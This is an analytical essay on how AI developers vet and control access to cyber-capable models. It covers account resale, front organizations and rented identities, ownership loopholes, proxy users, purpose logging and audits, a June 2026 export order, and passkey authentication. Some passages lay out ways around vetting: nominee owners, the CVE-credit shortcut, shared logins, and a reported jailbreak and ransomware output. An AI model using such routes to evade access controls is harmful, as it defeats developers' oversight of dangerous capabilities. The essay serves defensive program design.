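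The seller would take a greater risk too. An account merchant loses little when a developer bans an account registered with a fake name and a disposable phone number. An approved security professional has given the developer a real identity, and could lose both their access and their job. At an approved firm, one careless sale might lead the developer to cut off every colleague as well. These risks should raise the price and discourage many people from selling, though someone using a rented identity would worry less.

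Vetted accounts would also be much harder to replace. IT之家 reports that some sellers guarantee access and supply new credentials for free if a developer bans the first account. That works when sellers can create accounts in bulk, but replacing an approved organization could require another legal entity, another application and another person willing to pass an identity check. In the upper tiers, which mostly admit organizations, a ban could cut off a supply that took months to build.

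So bans should work better against resale of vetted access than against ordinary relays, if the developer notices the transfer. A vetted account is also a poor source for a busy relay, because traffic from hundreds of customers would be conspicuous, and the seller would be risking a scarce account for cheap requests that any ordinary account could handle.

The first of two important exceptions is that some buyers don't need lasting access. A software developer who uses Claude every day will be annoyed when an account disappears after an afternoon, but an afternoon may be enough for an attacker who needs one working exploit. The attacker will still have the exploit after the account is banned.

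Second, stolen credentials don't follow this pricing. A thief who infects thousands of computers may unknowingly collect an approved organization's key and sell it to a pool with the others. Some relay customers would then get a model that refuses less than usual, at the ordinary discount, even though nobody meant to sell vetted access. Nobody has reported such a case. But MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that relays mix traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious activity difficult to detect. A developer that looks only for advertisements of vetted access would miss this kind of leak.

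## Checking applicants for front organizations and borrowed identities

Vetted accounts are hard to replace only if the check on new applicants is hard to pass. Front organizations try to pass it, and so do people who rent out their identities. These people show genuine documents and then let a stranger work under their name. If either kind of applicant succeeds, the developer itself issues the credential.

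OpenAI and Anthropic publish what they ask of applicants but say little about how many front organizations they catch. Most of the evidence about rented identities comes from remote jobs, and some comes from ordinary AI accounts.

### What every applicant has to show

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a person to present a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and possibly take a live selfie. Scans, digital IDs and employee badges don't count. A separate company, Persona, collects and keeps the images. OpenAI's rules are similar, but its *API Organization Verification* adds that each person can verify only one account or organization, so a seller of rented identities needs a new person for every OpenAI account.

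Besides the registration details that Anthropic also requires, OpenAI may ask a business for a tax number, official documents and proof that the applicant has authority to act for the business. Proof of authority guards against someone who applies in the name of a real bank where they don't work. OpenAI may also check the answers against official registers and screen the business for risk.

These checks show that the business exists and that the applicant's face matches a genuine document, but not who will use the model or who is paying for the work. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, adds little to them. The organization describes its security work, states that it has certain login protections and accepts the terms, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

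A shell company could supply most of that. Two men in New Jersey set up several to make overseas workers seem to belong to legitimate American businesses, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The companies had bank accounts but no employees or operations. Defense Access includes Mythos, so a front organization would have a reason to apply. Whether such a company could get access depends on how closely Anthropic checks the company's description of its security work.

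### Extra proof for offensive work

Anthropic asks for more at Red Team Access, the tier for penetration testing and writing exploits. An in-house red team, which tests its employer's systems by attacking them, must provide all three items listed for it below. An established testing firm needs only one item from its list, and a small firm that has none of those must provide four others. The requirements are Anthropic's, but the estimates of what a front organization would have to do to meet them are rough judgments.

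| Applicant | Proof | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | A security audit certificate or report, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a program that has paid outsiders for finding flaws for at least a year | High, because auditors, investors or outside researchers would have to be fooled or paid |
| In-house red team | The team's name, leader and size, and confirmation that someone with authority approves each test | Almost nothing, because these are the applicant's own statements |
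| In-house red team | Certified testers, published work or a redacted internal test report | Low, because the applicant can choose the report and write it |
| Established firm | Authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or full membership of FIRST, an association of security teams | High, because another body has to admit the firm |
| Established firm | A testing accreditation, such as CREST | High, because an assessor examines the firm |
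| Established firm | A recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE | Moderate, because it takes one real discovery |
| Small firm | A business registration at least a year old | Low, for an owner who can wait or buy an existing company |
| Small firm | Public information about its testing services | The price of a website |
| Small firm | Two testers with offensive security certificates | Two salaries, or two people willing to lend their names |
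| Small firm | A redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past year | Low for a document, higher for a reference if Anthropic calls the client |

The evidence that is hard to fake all depends on an outside body that Anthropic can contact or look up itself. Anthropic asks for links to public registers and certificate directories where they exist, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Redacted documents are much weaker evidence because they lack the client names and technical details a reviewer would need to check them.

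The CVE credit is the oddest item on the published list of requirements. One credit excuses a firm from all four requirements for small firms, including the year of registration, but it shows only that somebody at the firm can find a real flaw, which a capable attacker can also do. Anthropic says that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers may ask for more. If they don't, a front with one good hacker has an easier path to approval than an honest firm with two certified testers and no published discoveries.

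Certificates have a different weakness because they belong to people rather than to the firm. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea by Erick Prince, who had used his company, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers to American businesses. He knew that the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities. Anthropic's ID check covers the person who submits the application, who may not be one of the testers. Extending it to the two testers would make borrowed certificates harder to use and would take honest firms a few more minutes.

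A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. An applicant that asks for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its request. These rules are fair to a firm that sent the wrong certificate, but they also let a front organization learn by trial and error how to pass, unless Anthropic compares each application with those it has rejected.

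### Who owns the applicant

A genuine company with qualified testers may still be owned by a firm that the developer would refuse. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions where it doesn't offer its models, including China. The rule applies to both ordinary and vetted access, whether customers reach Claude directly or through a cloud service. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that Chinese companies had been getting around the earlier regional limits through foreign subsidiaries, a growing number of them in Singapore. The change could cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

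Indirect ownership is difficult to check. Suppose a testing firm in Singapore applies for access. Its founders own 40% of it, and a Singaporean holding company owns the other 60%. A company based in Shenzhen owns 70% of the holding company, but a reviewer who checks only the testing firm's own list of shareholders finds no Chinese owner.

Multiplying the two stakes puts the Shenzhen company's share at 42% (0.70 × 0.60), which is under the limit. The share can also be measured by control. The Shenzhen company owns a majority of the holding company, so it decides how the holding company votes its 60% of the testing firm. By that measure the applicant is majority-owned from China, and Anthropic should refuse it.

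Neither The Decoder nor Qian reports which method Anthropic uses. Following control fits the purpose of the rule better. Anthropic worries that the law in such countries can compel a company to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and the Shenzhen company could pass that pressure down to the testing firm even with an economic stake of only 42%. A joint venture split exactly in half would pass under either method, since the limit is *more than* 50%.

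Now suppose the Shenzhen company transfers its shares to a lawyer in Singapore, who privately agrees to hold them on its behalf and vote as it instructs. The lawyer is a nominee owner. Chinese ownership falls to zero by both methods, though control of the firm hasn't changed. A reviewer could ask who paid for the shares and who receives the dividends, but a front would probably lie. Getting the answers signed would still help the developer, because a false answer gives clear grounds for closing the account if the truth comes out.

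A hired intermediary doesn't need to lie about ownership. If Singaporeans really own the testing firm, and the Shenzhen company is only a client that pays it to query the model, the ownership rule doesn't apply. The developer would have to ask about the firm's clients and limit which ones it may serve.

### Fraud through security research programs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

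Anthropic also said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". Developers rarely admit in public that people have abused a vetting route.

Anthropic's February remark shows that people got fraudulent accounts by posing as security researchers, often enough for Anthropic to change its checks. The remark must concern arrangements that predate the Cyber Verification Program, because Anthropic introduced that program about two months later, alongside Claude Opus 4.7 (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). Anthropic didn't say how many of the accounts were obtained through security research. The attraction may have been cheap usage rather than weaker safeguards, since startups often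 get free credits and anyone training a model needs a huge number of answers. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million exchanges.

Anthropic identified the real users from their traffic, after the sign-up checks had evidently failed to expose them. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

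### People who pass the check for someone else

According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete an identity check in person for an account that then goes to someone else. This is thin evidence of how common the practice is, as is the rest of what she says about the trade in ordinary accounts. She cites a better-documented precedent in Worldcoin, a project that gives people a digital identity in return for an iris scan. Dealers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

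Court records from the United States provide much stronger evidence. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies, under other people's identities, to earn money for its government. None of these cases involved vetted AI access, but the employers faced a similar problem because they checked a person once, over the internet, and then gave that person a login.

The closest parallel is the case of Minh Vong, who worked in a nail salon in Maryland. In March 2023, he joined a video interview with the chief executive of a Virginia technology company and held up his own driver's license and US passport. The company hired him, sent him a laptop and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. A man in Shenyang, China, then did the programming through remote access software that Vong had installed. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced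 for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes the programmer as probably North Korean.

A photo ID and a live selfie would not have stopped Vong, because he was who he said he was. His résumé, however, falsely claimed a degree and 16 years of experience. Fortune reports that a senior developer had earlier interviewed someone calling himself Vong and taken a screenshot. The company took another screenshot when Vong showed his documents. The authorities believe the two pictures show different people, which would mean that one man demonstrated the skills and another proved his identity. Apparently nobody compared the pictures in time. An AI developer that accepts a security certificate from one source and a selfie from another could make the same mistake.

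Other helpers operated on a larger scale. Oleksandr Didenko ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the largest scheme in the table by both money and number of employers.

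| Defendant | Part in the scheme | Employers | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minh Vong | Lent his own identity | At least 13 | Over $970,000 | 15 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Ran shell companies and kept employers' laptops in the US for workers using more than 80 stolen identities | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Managed up to 871 identities | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
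| Christina Chapman | Helped overseas workers pose as Americans | Over 300 | Over $17 million | 102 months |
| Erick Prince | Supplied "certified" workers through his company | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | Pleaded guilty in November 2025 |

People have lent their identities for as little as a few thousand dollars. Three men in Georgia lent theirs to the workers between 2019 and 2022, and two of the men also took drug tests for them. One of those two, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397. The Justice Department puts the other two men's earnings at about $3,450 and $4,500.

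Some of the identities had already passed much deeper checks than an AI developer makes. In October 2026, a defense contractor in Virginia pleaded guilty to letting foreigners apply for jobs in his name. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they used his top secret clearance in applications for almost 100 jobs. *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reports that the applications led to nine offers, and that the man also let the group use a third person's identity.

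*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning that North Koreans are paying Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities and submit fingerprints. The North Koreans look for people under financial stress and for identities suited to jobs that require a security clearance. If an application for AI access required a fingerprint or a video call, they could therefore pay someone to complete that step too.

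Investigators solved these cases, so we can't tell from them how often such schemes fail at the first check. The motive also differs, since a remote job pays a salary and a vetted account costs money to use. Far fewer people would rent an identity for vetted access, but those who did would probably have a more dangerous purpose. An AI developer is also less likely to notice them than an employer, which holds meetings with its staff.

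### Whether stricter checks only feed the market

Qian objects that every new barrier creates a business for people who know how to get past it. Identity checks have produced a trade in ID cards and faces. Anthropic began to require live selfies from some ordinary users in April 2026, and Qian thinks live selfies have had the same effect.

For ordinary accounts, she is probably right. If recruiting someone to pass a face check costs $30, a seller who loses fifty accounts to a ban can replace them for $1,500, a minor expense for a busy relay service.

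Supporters of stricter checks can reply that the checks make fraud more expensive and leave evidence behind. The first point is much stronger for the upper tiers of vetted access, where whoever runs a banned front has to replace a whole company, not just one person's identity. This should deter petty criminals and bulk resellers, but it won't deter an intelligence service or an organization like the North Korean one, which has paid helpers in the United States for years.

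The evidence helps investigators, but mostly against the helpers. Vong went to prison, while the Justice Department still refers to the man in Shenyang as John Doe. Eight other people charged in the Wang case remain at large. The risk of up to 20 years in prison gives an American good reason to refuse an offer that might bring in a few thousand dollars, but someone recruited abroad for $30 has much less to fear from an American prosecutor. Evidence also tends to arrive too late to stop an attacker who needs the model only briefly.

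Qian raises another problem, which the reply does not address. A dealer who has recorded someone's face for an AI account can resell the recording for use in fraudulent bank accounts or deepfakes, and the person in the recording may face the legal consequences. If more accounts require a face, dealers will recruit more people. That is a good reason to require live checks only for vetted programs and a limited number of suspicious accounts, where they protect something valuable.

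### The burden on independent researchers

Independent researchers have the least evidence to show a reviewer. They may have no company, clients or annual report, and both developers generally limit individuals to the lower tiers. A one-person testing business could apply to Anthropic as an organization, but it can't produce two certified testers. The CVE credit is its best chance of getting Red Team Access, so removing that option to stop front organizations would also exclude some honest specialists.

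Even the lower tier can be hard to get. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes passing the ID check and then repeatedly getting a message that either the check had failed or the account was ineligible. Support staff couldn't find out which. The user had got into Anthropic's program immediately.

Another forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), includes a report from a user who lost access in August after being approved for more than a month. OpenAI asked the user to verify again and then returned a "definitive" finding of ineligibility. These are individual complaints, but OpenAI has confirmed the underlying error and apologized. It says it removed access from affected individual accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. Those users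 had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

Anthropic's older, single-level program had the opposite fault. Helton, who does offensive security work, ran into the new safeguards in April 2026 while asking Claude Code about configuration options in a programming tool. He applied and got approval within a few days, through a process that he writes "wasn't exactly robust". He then found that the model would write ransomware, which the program still prohibited.

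Developers have a reason not to explain refusals in detail, because a front organization could use the explanation to fix its application. But without an explanation, an honest researcher can't correct a mistake. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic offers to look into failed verifications and can access the records at Persona to review an appeal. OpenAI could review refusals too, without publishing its screening rules, by having a person re-examine the file when an applicant passes the ID check but is still refused.

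## Deciding who may use the access, and for whom

After an organization passes the check, the developer limits who in the organization may use the access and whose work they may do with it. The organization's administrators then choose individuals within those limits. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, a customer may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need. Anthropic publishes much more detailed rules for its Cyber Verification Program.

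### Users, seats and named teams

In July 2026, Anthropic's program had a single tier, and approval covered an organization's account with no published limit on users, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Anthropic now allows up to 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, the tier for testing systems such as power grids. Defense Access still has no default limit for organizations.

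Vetted access doesn't work in the default workspace of Claude Console, where companies manage their API use, so an administrator has to pick the users and add them to another workspace. Anthropic advises companies to keep Specialized Access for the small group whose work is still blocked in Red Team Access.

Anthropic may find it hard to enforce the rule that new users in the two upper tiers must belong to the team named in the application. It asks an in-house red team for its leader and approximate headcount but doesn't list the other members' names among the things to prepare, so it may be unable to tell who belongs to the team. It could notice if a team of 12 suddenly had 40 users, but not if an administrator replaced one tester with an outsider. Asking for names, and for a short notice whenever they change, would solve much of this problem with little extra work for the firm.

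Every administrator of the organization counts as a user, even one who never uses the model. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but an administrator can presumably grant themselves access at any time. If the organization exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses vetted access until the number of users is back within it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the cutoff slightly more narrowly, as affecting the workspaces assigned to the program, so a firm with two tiers may be able to keep the one still within its limit.

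Suppose a firm has 20 testers, 6 administrators and 4 contractors, and nobody has two of these roles. The testers and administrators take up 26 of the 75 Red Team Access seats. Adding the contractors would bring the total to 30, well under the limit.

The firm would exceed its 25-seat limit if it gave everyone Specialized Access. The administrators take 6 seats, which leaves 19 for testers. Adding a twentieth tester brings the count to 26, and all the testers lose access. The firm could remove one administrator to get back to 25, but it would do better to ask who needs the tier. If 7 testers do, the firm uses 13 seats and has room for changes.

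The 4 contractors are a harder problem. If they work for an outside testing firm, Anthropic wants that firm to apply for itself. Its testers would be working for a customer, so the firm would also need a separate approval to serve customers, which it can request only once it has a tier. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks and requests to serve customers in about one week, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. A contractor on a two-week job would finish before the approvals arrived.

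The firm would then be tempted to let the contractor borrow a tester's login, which the limits are meant to prevent. Anthropic could reduce the temptation by offering a temporary seat to a named contractor who passes an ID check.

Another weakness of seat limits is that they count accounts rather than people. Two testers who share a login take up one seat, so a firm at its limit has a reason to share logins. An approved tester could also build an internal chatbot that sends anyone's question through the approved workspace, presumably without using more seats. The limits are still useful because they keep down the number of logins that someone could steal, lend or sell, and because a firm that has to ration seats must think about who needs one.

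Anthropic advises that people who don't do security work should not have vetted access, but a firm on a Team plan can't follow this advice because approval covers every user. If a software company has 40 people on a Team plan and 3 of them do security work, the other 37 also get the looser safeguards. On an Enterprise plan, the company could give access to only those 3.

Anthropic limits the damage by keeping the two upper tiers off Team plans. But Defense Access includes Mythos, and each of those 37 people has a login that a thief could use. They are also less likely than a security team to know that their accounts have special access. It would be safer to let Team administrators select users, as Enterprise administrators already can.

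### Work for customers

Anthropic separates internal use from external use. Internal use is security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also includes bug bounty research, in which companies reward outsiders for finding flaws in their products, if the researcher works independently and not for a client. So the distinction depends on both who owns the code and whom the work is for.

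External use means security work for customers, or a product customers use. A firm needs separate approval for each service or product, and must name a company officer who signs off on it. The last column of the table is a judgment about what the rules leave open.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the rule prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Approved staff, for their own organization | A firm serving any number of outsiders under one approval | Staff can hide whom the work is for |
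| Managed service | Approved staff, for a customer | Customers prompting the model or reading its raw answers | A customer can lie about owning the system under test |
| Constrained product | Software that the approved firm wrote | Customers giving the model their own instructions | A customer can submit someone else's code |
| Unconstrained product (not yet available) | The customer, at least in part | Unchecked customers using the model almost as approved users do | A firm can offer one without permission |

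A company might sell a scanner that finds flaws in software. Its customers upload their code and receive a report in a fixed format. This is a constrained product because the company wrote the instructions to the model. If the company adds a box where customers can type questions, the product becomes unconstrained, and the company would then be running something close to a relay service.

Even with a fixed format, the scanner could help an attacker by listing the flaws in a stolen program. Anthropic requires data retention for constrained products, so it keeps a record of the requests and could investigate if a customer misused the scanner.

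Companies with vetted access may also use Claude for ordinary business. In Claude Console, they can keep customer traffic in a workspace without vetted access. A company on a Team plan can't separate customer traffic from vetted work, so Anthropic tells it not to use that organization to serve customers until Anthropic has approved the service or product.

Sharing findings is different from sharing access. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its earlier position to let Mythos users tell others about cyber threats that might also affect them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). This makes sense for defense, because a flaw in shared software threatens everyone who runs it. But a finding can be as useful as a login to someone who wants to attack a particular system, so giving a working exploit to whoever requested it is much riskier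 than warning the people who can fix the flaw.

Anthropic considers whom an applicant's work is ultimately for. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. This review affects who is admitted, but it can't detect a client whom the applicant conceals or takes on later.

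### Proxy users

An approved person who submits requests for an outsider is acting as a proxy user. How serious a problem this is depends on who is asking and how often, as three invented cases show.

A tester's friend runs a small online shop and finds a strange file on its server. The tester asks the model about the file and texts back the answer. This is outside internal use, since the server belongs to neither the tester nor the tester's employer, but it probably does no harm. The tester may not realize it breaks a rule.

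Another employee runs requests every week for a client, though the firm has approval only for internal use. The work may be legitimate, and Anthropic might approve it as a managed service if the firm applied. Without that approval, nobody has established that the client owns the systems, and the client may be choosing the questions and reading the raw answers.

In the worst case, a tester asks for a working exploit on behalf of a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. An outsider may have paid or threatened the tester, or invented a consultancy that needs help with an urgent job. The request could closely resemble the tester's normal work, especially if the outsider chose the tester because of that work.

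All three would pass any login check, and even a face scan before every question would correctly show a match. The developer would need to know who wanted the answer, and that information exists only in the tester's mind, in messages outside the developer's systems and, sometimes, in the requests themselves.

There is no well-documented public case of a proxy user with vetted AI access. Police databases provide the closest parallel. Flock Safety runs a network of more than 80,000 license plate cameras in the United States, which police can use to search for a car across thousands of towns. The federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, but local officers searched the network on its behalf.

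In May 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported on search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. It counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state officers had made at the federal government's request, as an "informal" favor, or with a possible immigration focus. The last group may include searches that nobody else had asked for, so the number of proxy searches may be lower. Such help is legal in some states but can break state law in others, including Washington.

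The officers' logins were genuine. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) reports that the searches came to light only because officers had typed "ICE", "illegal immigration" or something similar in the reason field. An officer who wanted to hide the favor could have typed "investigation", as many users did.

### Asking for a purpose and checking it

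Flock's experience suggests that a **stated purpose** is worth recording, even though it is easy to fake. Many people answer honestly when they see nothing wrong with what they are doing, and a false answer is evidence that the person knew better. A vetted-access program could ask users for a purpose at the start of each project. Anthropic's September 2026 approval email already limited the looser safeguards to the uses the applicant had described, but a single description from an application form soon becomes too general to check against a particular request.

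People also learn which reasons to leave out of the record. In August 2026, two civil rights groups, S.T.O.P. (2026) and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, reported that New York officers appeared to have concealed some immigration searches by entering vague reasons or none. The groups inferred this from patterns in the searches, which is weaker evidence than an officer's own entry.

**Case numbers** are harder to fake if they lead to a record that somebody else made, but they are only better than a stated reason if someone looks them up. Flock Safety has let police administrators require one for each search since July 2025, and also lets them replace free text with a menu of reasons. A menu prevents meaningless entries but gives a dishonest user a list of acceptable answers.

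Security firms already have records they could check requests against, because a proper penetration test begins with written permission that lists the systems the testers may attack. A firm could number each approved test, attach the number to the requests made for it, and compare the targets in those requests with the permission. A question about a hospital's network would stand out if it carried the number of a bank's test. This wouldn't work as well for malware analysis or open-ended research, which may have no target to compare.

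Under **peer review**, a second person checks a request before the user gets an answer. The FBI has tried something similar with communications that US agencies collect under Section 702, a surveillance law aimed at foreigners abroad. The FBI changed its procedures after staff had for years improperly searched this material for information about Americans. A 2024 law required staff to get approval from a supervisor or attorney before most searches for information about Americans, as Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) describes.

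The share of searches that followed the rules rose to 96% after reforms in 2021 and 2022, according to an FBI audit that HSToday reported. The FBI called this "a 14% improvement", so the earlier figure was 82% if it meant percentage points, or about 84% if it meant a relative increase. Of the later searches about Americans that the Justice Department reviewed, 98.9% followed the rules, according to a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

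These figures are encouraging, but the FBI made several changes at once, so the improvement can't all be credited to prior approval. The Justice Department's inspector general had looked at only one year and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". The reviewers also judged the reasons staff gave them, so they were probably better at catching carelessness than a plausible lie.

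A coding agent may send hundreds of requests in an afternoon, so nobody could approve each one. A second tester could instead approve each project and look at a few of the conversations later. The reviewer should know the firm's clients but should not report to the person under review. A manager who arranged the outside work should not review it either, because they would approve it.

**Audits** can find what earlier checks missed, but only if somebody does them. Flock gives police departments monthly lists of searches. When the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked 48 agencies in Washington for their lists, the city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports. Five other cities refused to release lists of outside searches, arguing that their agencies had not reviewed them.

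An audit is much more likely to catch regular proxy use than a single favor. Suppose an auditor reads a random 5% of a tester's sessions and always recognizes outside work. The auditor then has a 5% chance of catching a single improper session. If there are 40 improper sessions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the auditor recognizes outside work only half the time, that chance falls to about 64%.

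The firm is better placed than the developer to do this because it knows which projects its people are working on, and in some cases it may be the only one that can. Anthropic normally requires data retention in the program, but organizations with an exemption can use the models internally without it, so Anthropic has less to examine later.

How much each measure would help with the three cases is a matter of judgment:

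| Measure | One question for a friend | Weekly work for a client | Work for a hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | May remind the tester of the rule | Makes the tester lie repeatedly or admit the work | Little help against a prepared lie |
| Case number | No real case exists, but the tester can borrow a number | Strong, if someone compares the targets | Strong, unless the target is part of a real test |
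| Peer review | Too slow for a quick question | Strong, if the reviewer knows the clients | Some help, if the reviewer is independent |
| Audit | Will probably miss it | Likely to find it within months | May come after the exploit has been used |

Firms shouldn't spend much effort on questions that users ask for a friend. A short explanation of the rule and an easy way to ask permission would deal with most of these favors. Case numbers and audits make more sense for regular outside work, which is probably more common than espionage and leaves more evidence. For hostile use, the best protection is to keep the most capable tier small and compare targets before the model answers, because by the time of an audit the user would already have the exploit.

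### Eligibility by nationality in June 2026

For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government made nationality a condition of access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on June 9. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners, so the order affected both public and vetted access.

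On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

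The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic had not necessarily checked each employee's papers, even at organizations it had approved.

The order's limit on foreigners was a poor match for the problem that prompted it. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. The limit made more sense for the other danger Lutnick mentioned, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*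 (2026) adds that officials were worried about a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organizations for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had a list of known users that the government could approve.

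The exemption also stopped using nationality to decide which of those organizations' staff could use the model. The government approved the employer, and foreign employees could use the model on the same terms as their American colleagues. This approach is close to Anthropic's own system.

The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

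The order's legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. But the practical objections matter more than the legal ones to anyone designing a vetted program.

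Nationality is a weak test for whether someone will pass on access. Minh Vong got a programming job that a man in China then did. Vong held a US passport, so a nationality check would have cleared him. It would also exclude many honest people. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to research cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

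Just Security recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct instead. US rules on defense exports already allow some employers to do this by asking about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The article is about staff at AI developers and suggests deeper checks for people with more dangerous access. Approved organizations could apply the same principle to their own users, with little extra checking for Defense Access and much more for Specialized Access.

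This would be fairer than a ban, but it has drawbacks. Someone with family in China could face far more questions than a colleague who is deeply in debt, though the colleague may be easier to bribe. The article therefore includes financial vulnerability among the things to check in the most sensitive roles. Privacy law can also discourage checks for foreign influence. In California, for example, an employer that hires an outside investigator may have to let the employee request a copy of the report.

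A similar order could come again. After this one, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. An employer can often find its employees' nationality in its hiring records. Anthropic would struggle to determine nationality, because even an applicant whose ID it checks may have shown only a driver's license, which usually doesn't show nationality.

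## Tying access to a person, device or machine

After an administrator chooses the users, the developer needs to check that later requests come from them. Its server can check only credentials, and most credentials work for anyone who has a copy. Developers are therefore moving vetted users to credentials that stay on one device or soon expire. These credentials make theft and casual sharing much harder, but they can't stop an approved user from deliberately helping an outsider.

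### Why copied secrets work

When someone logs in with a password, the browser sends it to the server, which lets the user in if the password matches its record. Anyone else who sends the same password gets in too. A fake login page can collect the password and use it on the real site within seconds. A texted confirmation code doesn't help much, because the fake page can ask for that too.

API keys and session tokens are just as easy to copy. Anthropic's *Authentication* advises customers not to put a key in a web page, because anyone who uses the page can read the key in its code. A thief who copies a session token skips the login, however strong it is.

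### How a passkey signs a challenge

When a user registers a passkey, their device creates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and sends the other, the public key, to the server. Only the private key can produce a signature, but the public key is enough to check one. Each login then has four steps:

1. The server sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the site that sent it.
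3. The user approves the login, for example by touching the device, and the device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge and address are correct.

A recording of this exchange is useless to a thief because the next login will have a different challenge. A fake site fails too, because its address doesn't match the one the passkey is tied to. Sharing also becomes more awkward, since Dana, the malware analyst who read her friend a code over the phone, would have no code to read out.

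Passkeys differ in where the private key is stored. A synced passkey is stored in a password manager, which copies it to the user's other devices, and some managers let users share it with other people. A hardware key is a small physical device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone, and its chip doesn't release the private key. The owner can lend a hardware key, but the borrower can't keep a copy.

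### OpenAI's hardware-key rule

OpenAI first set a login requirement for its cyber program in April 2026. Individuals who used its most permissive cyber models had to turn on Advanced Account Security by June 1 (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). This setting disables passwords, so users sign in with passkeys or hardware keys. Software passkeys met the requirement at the time.

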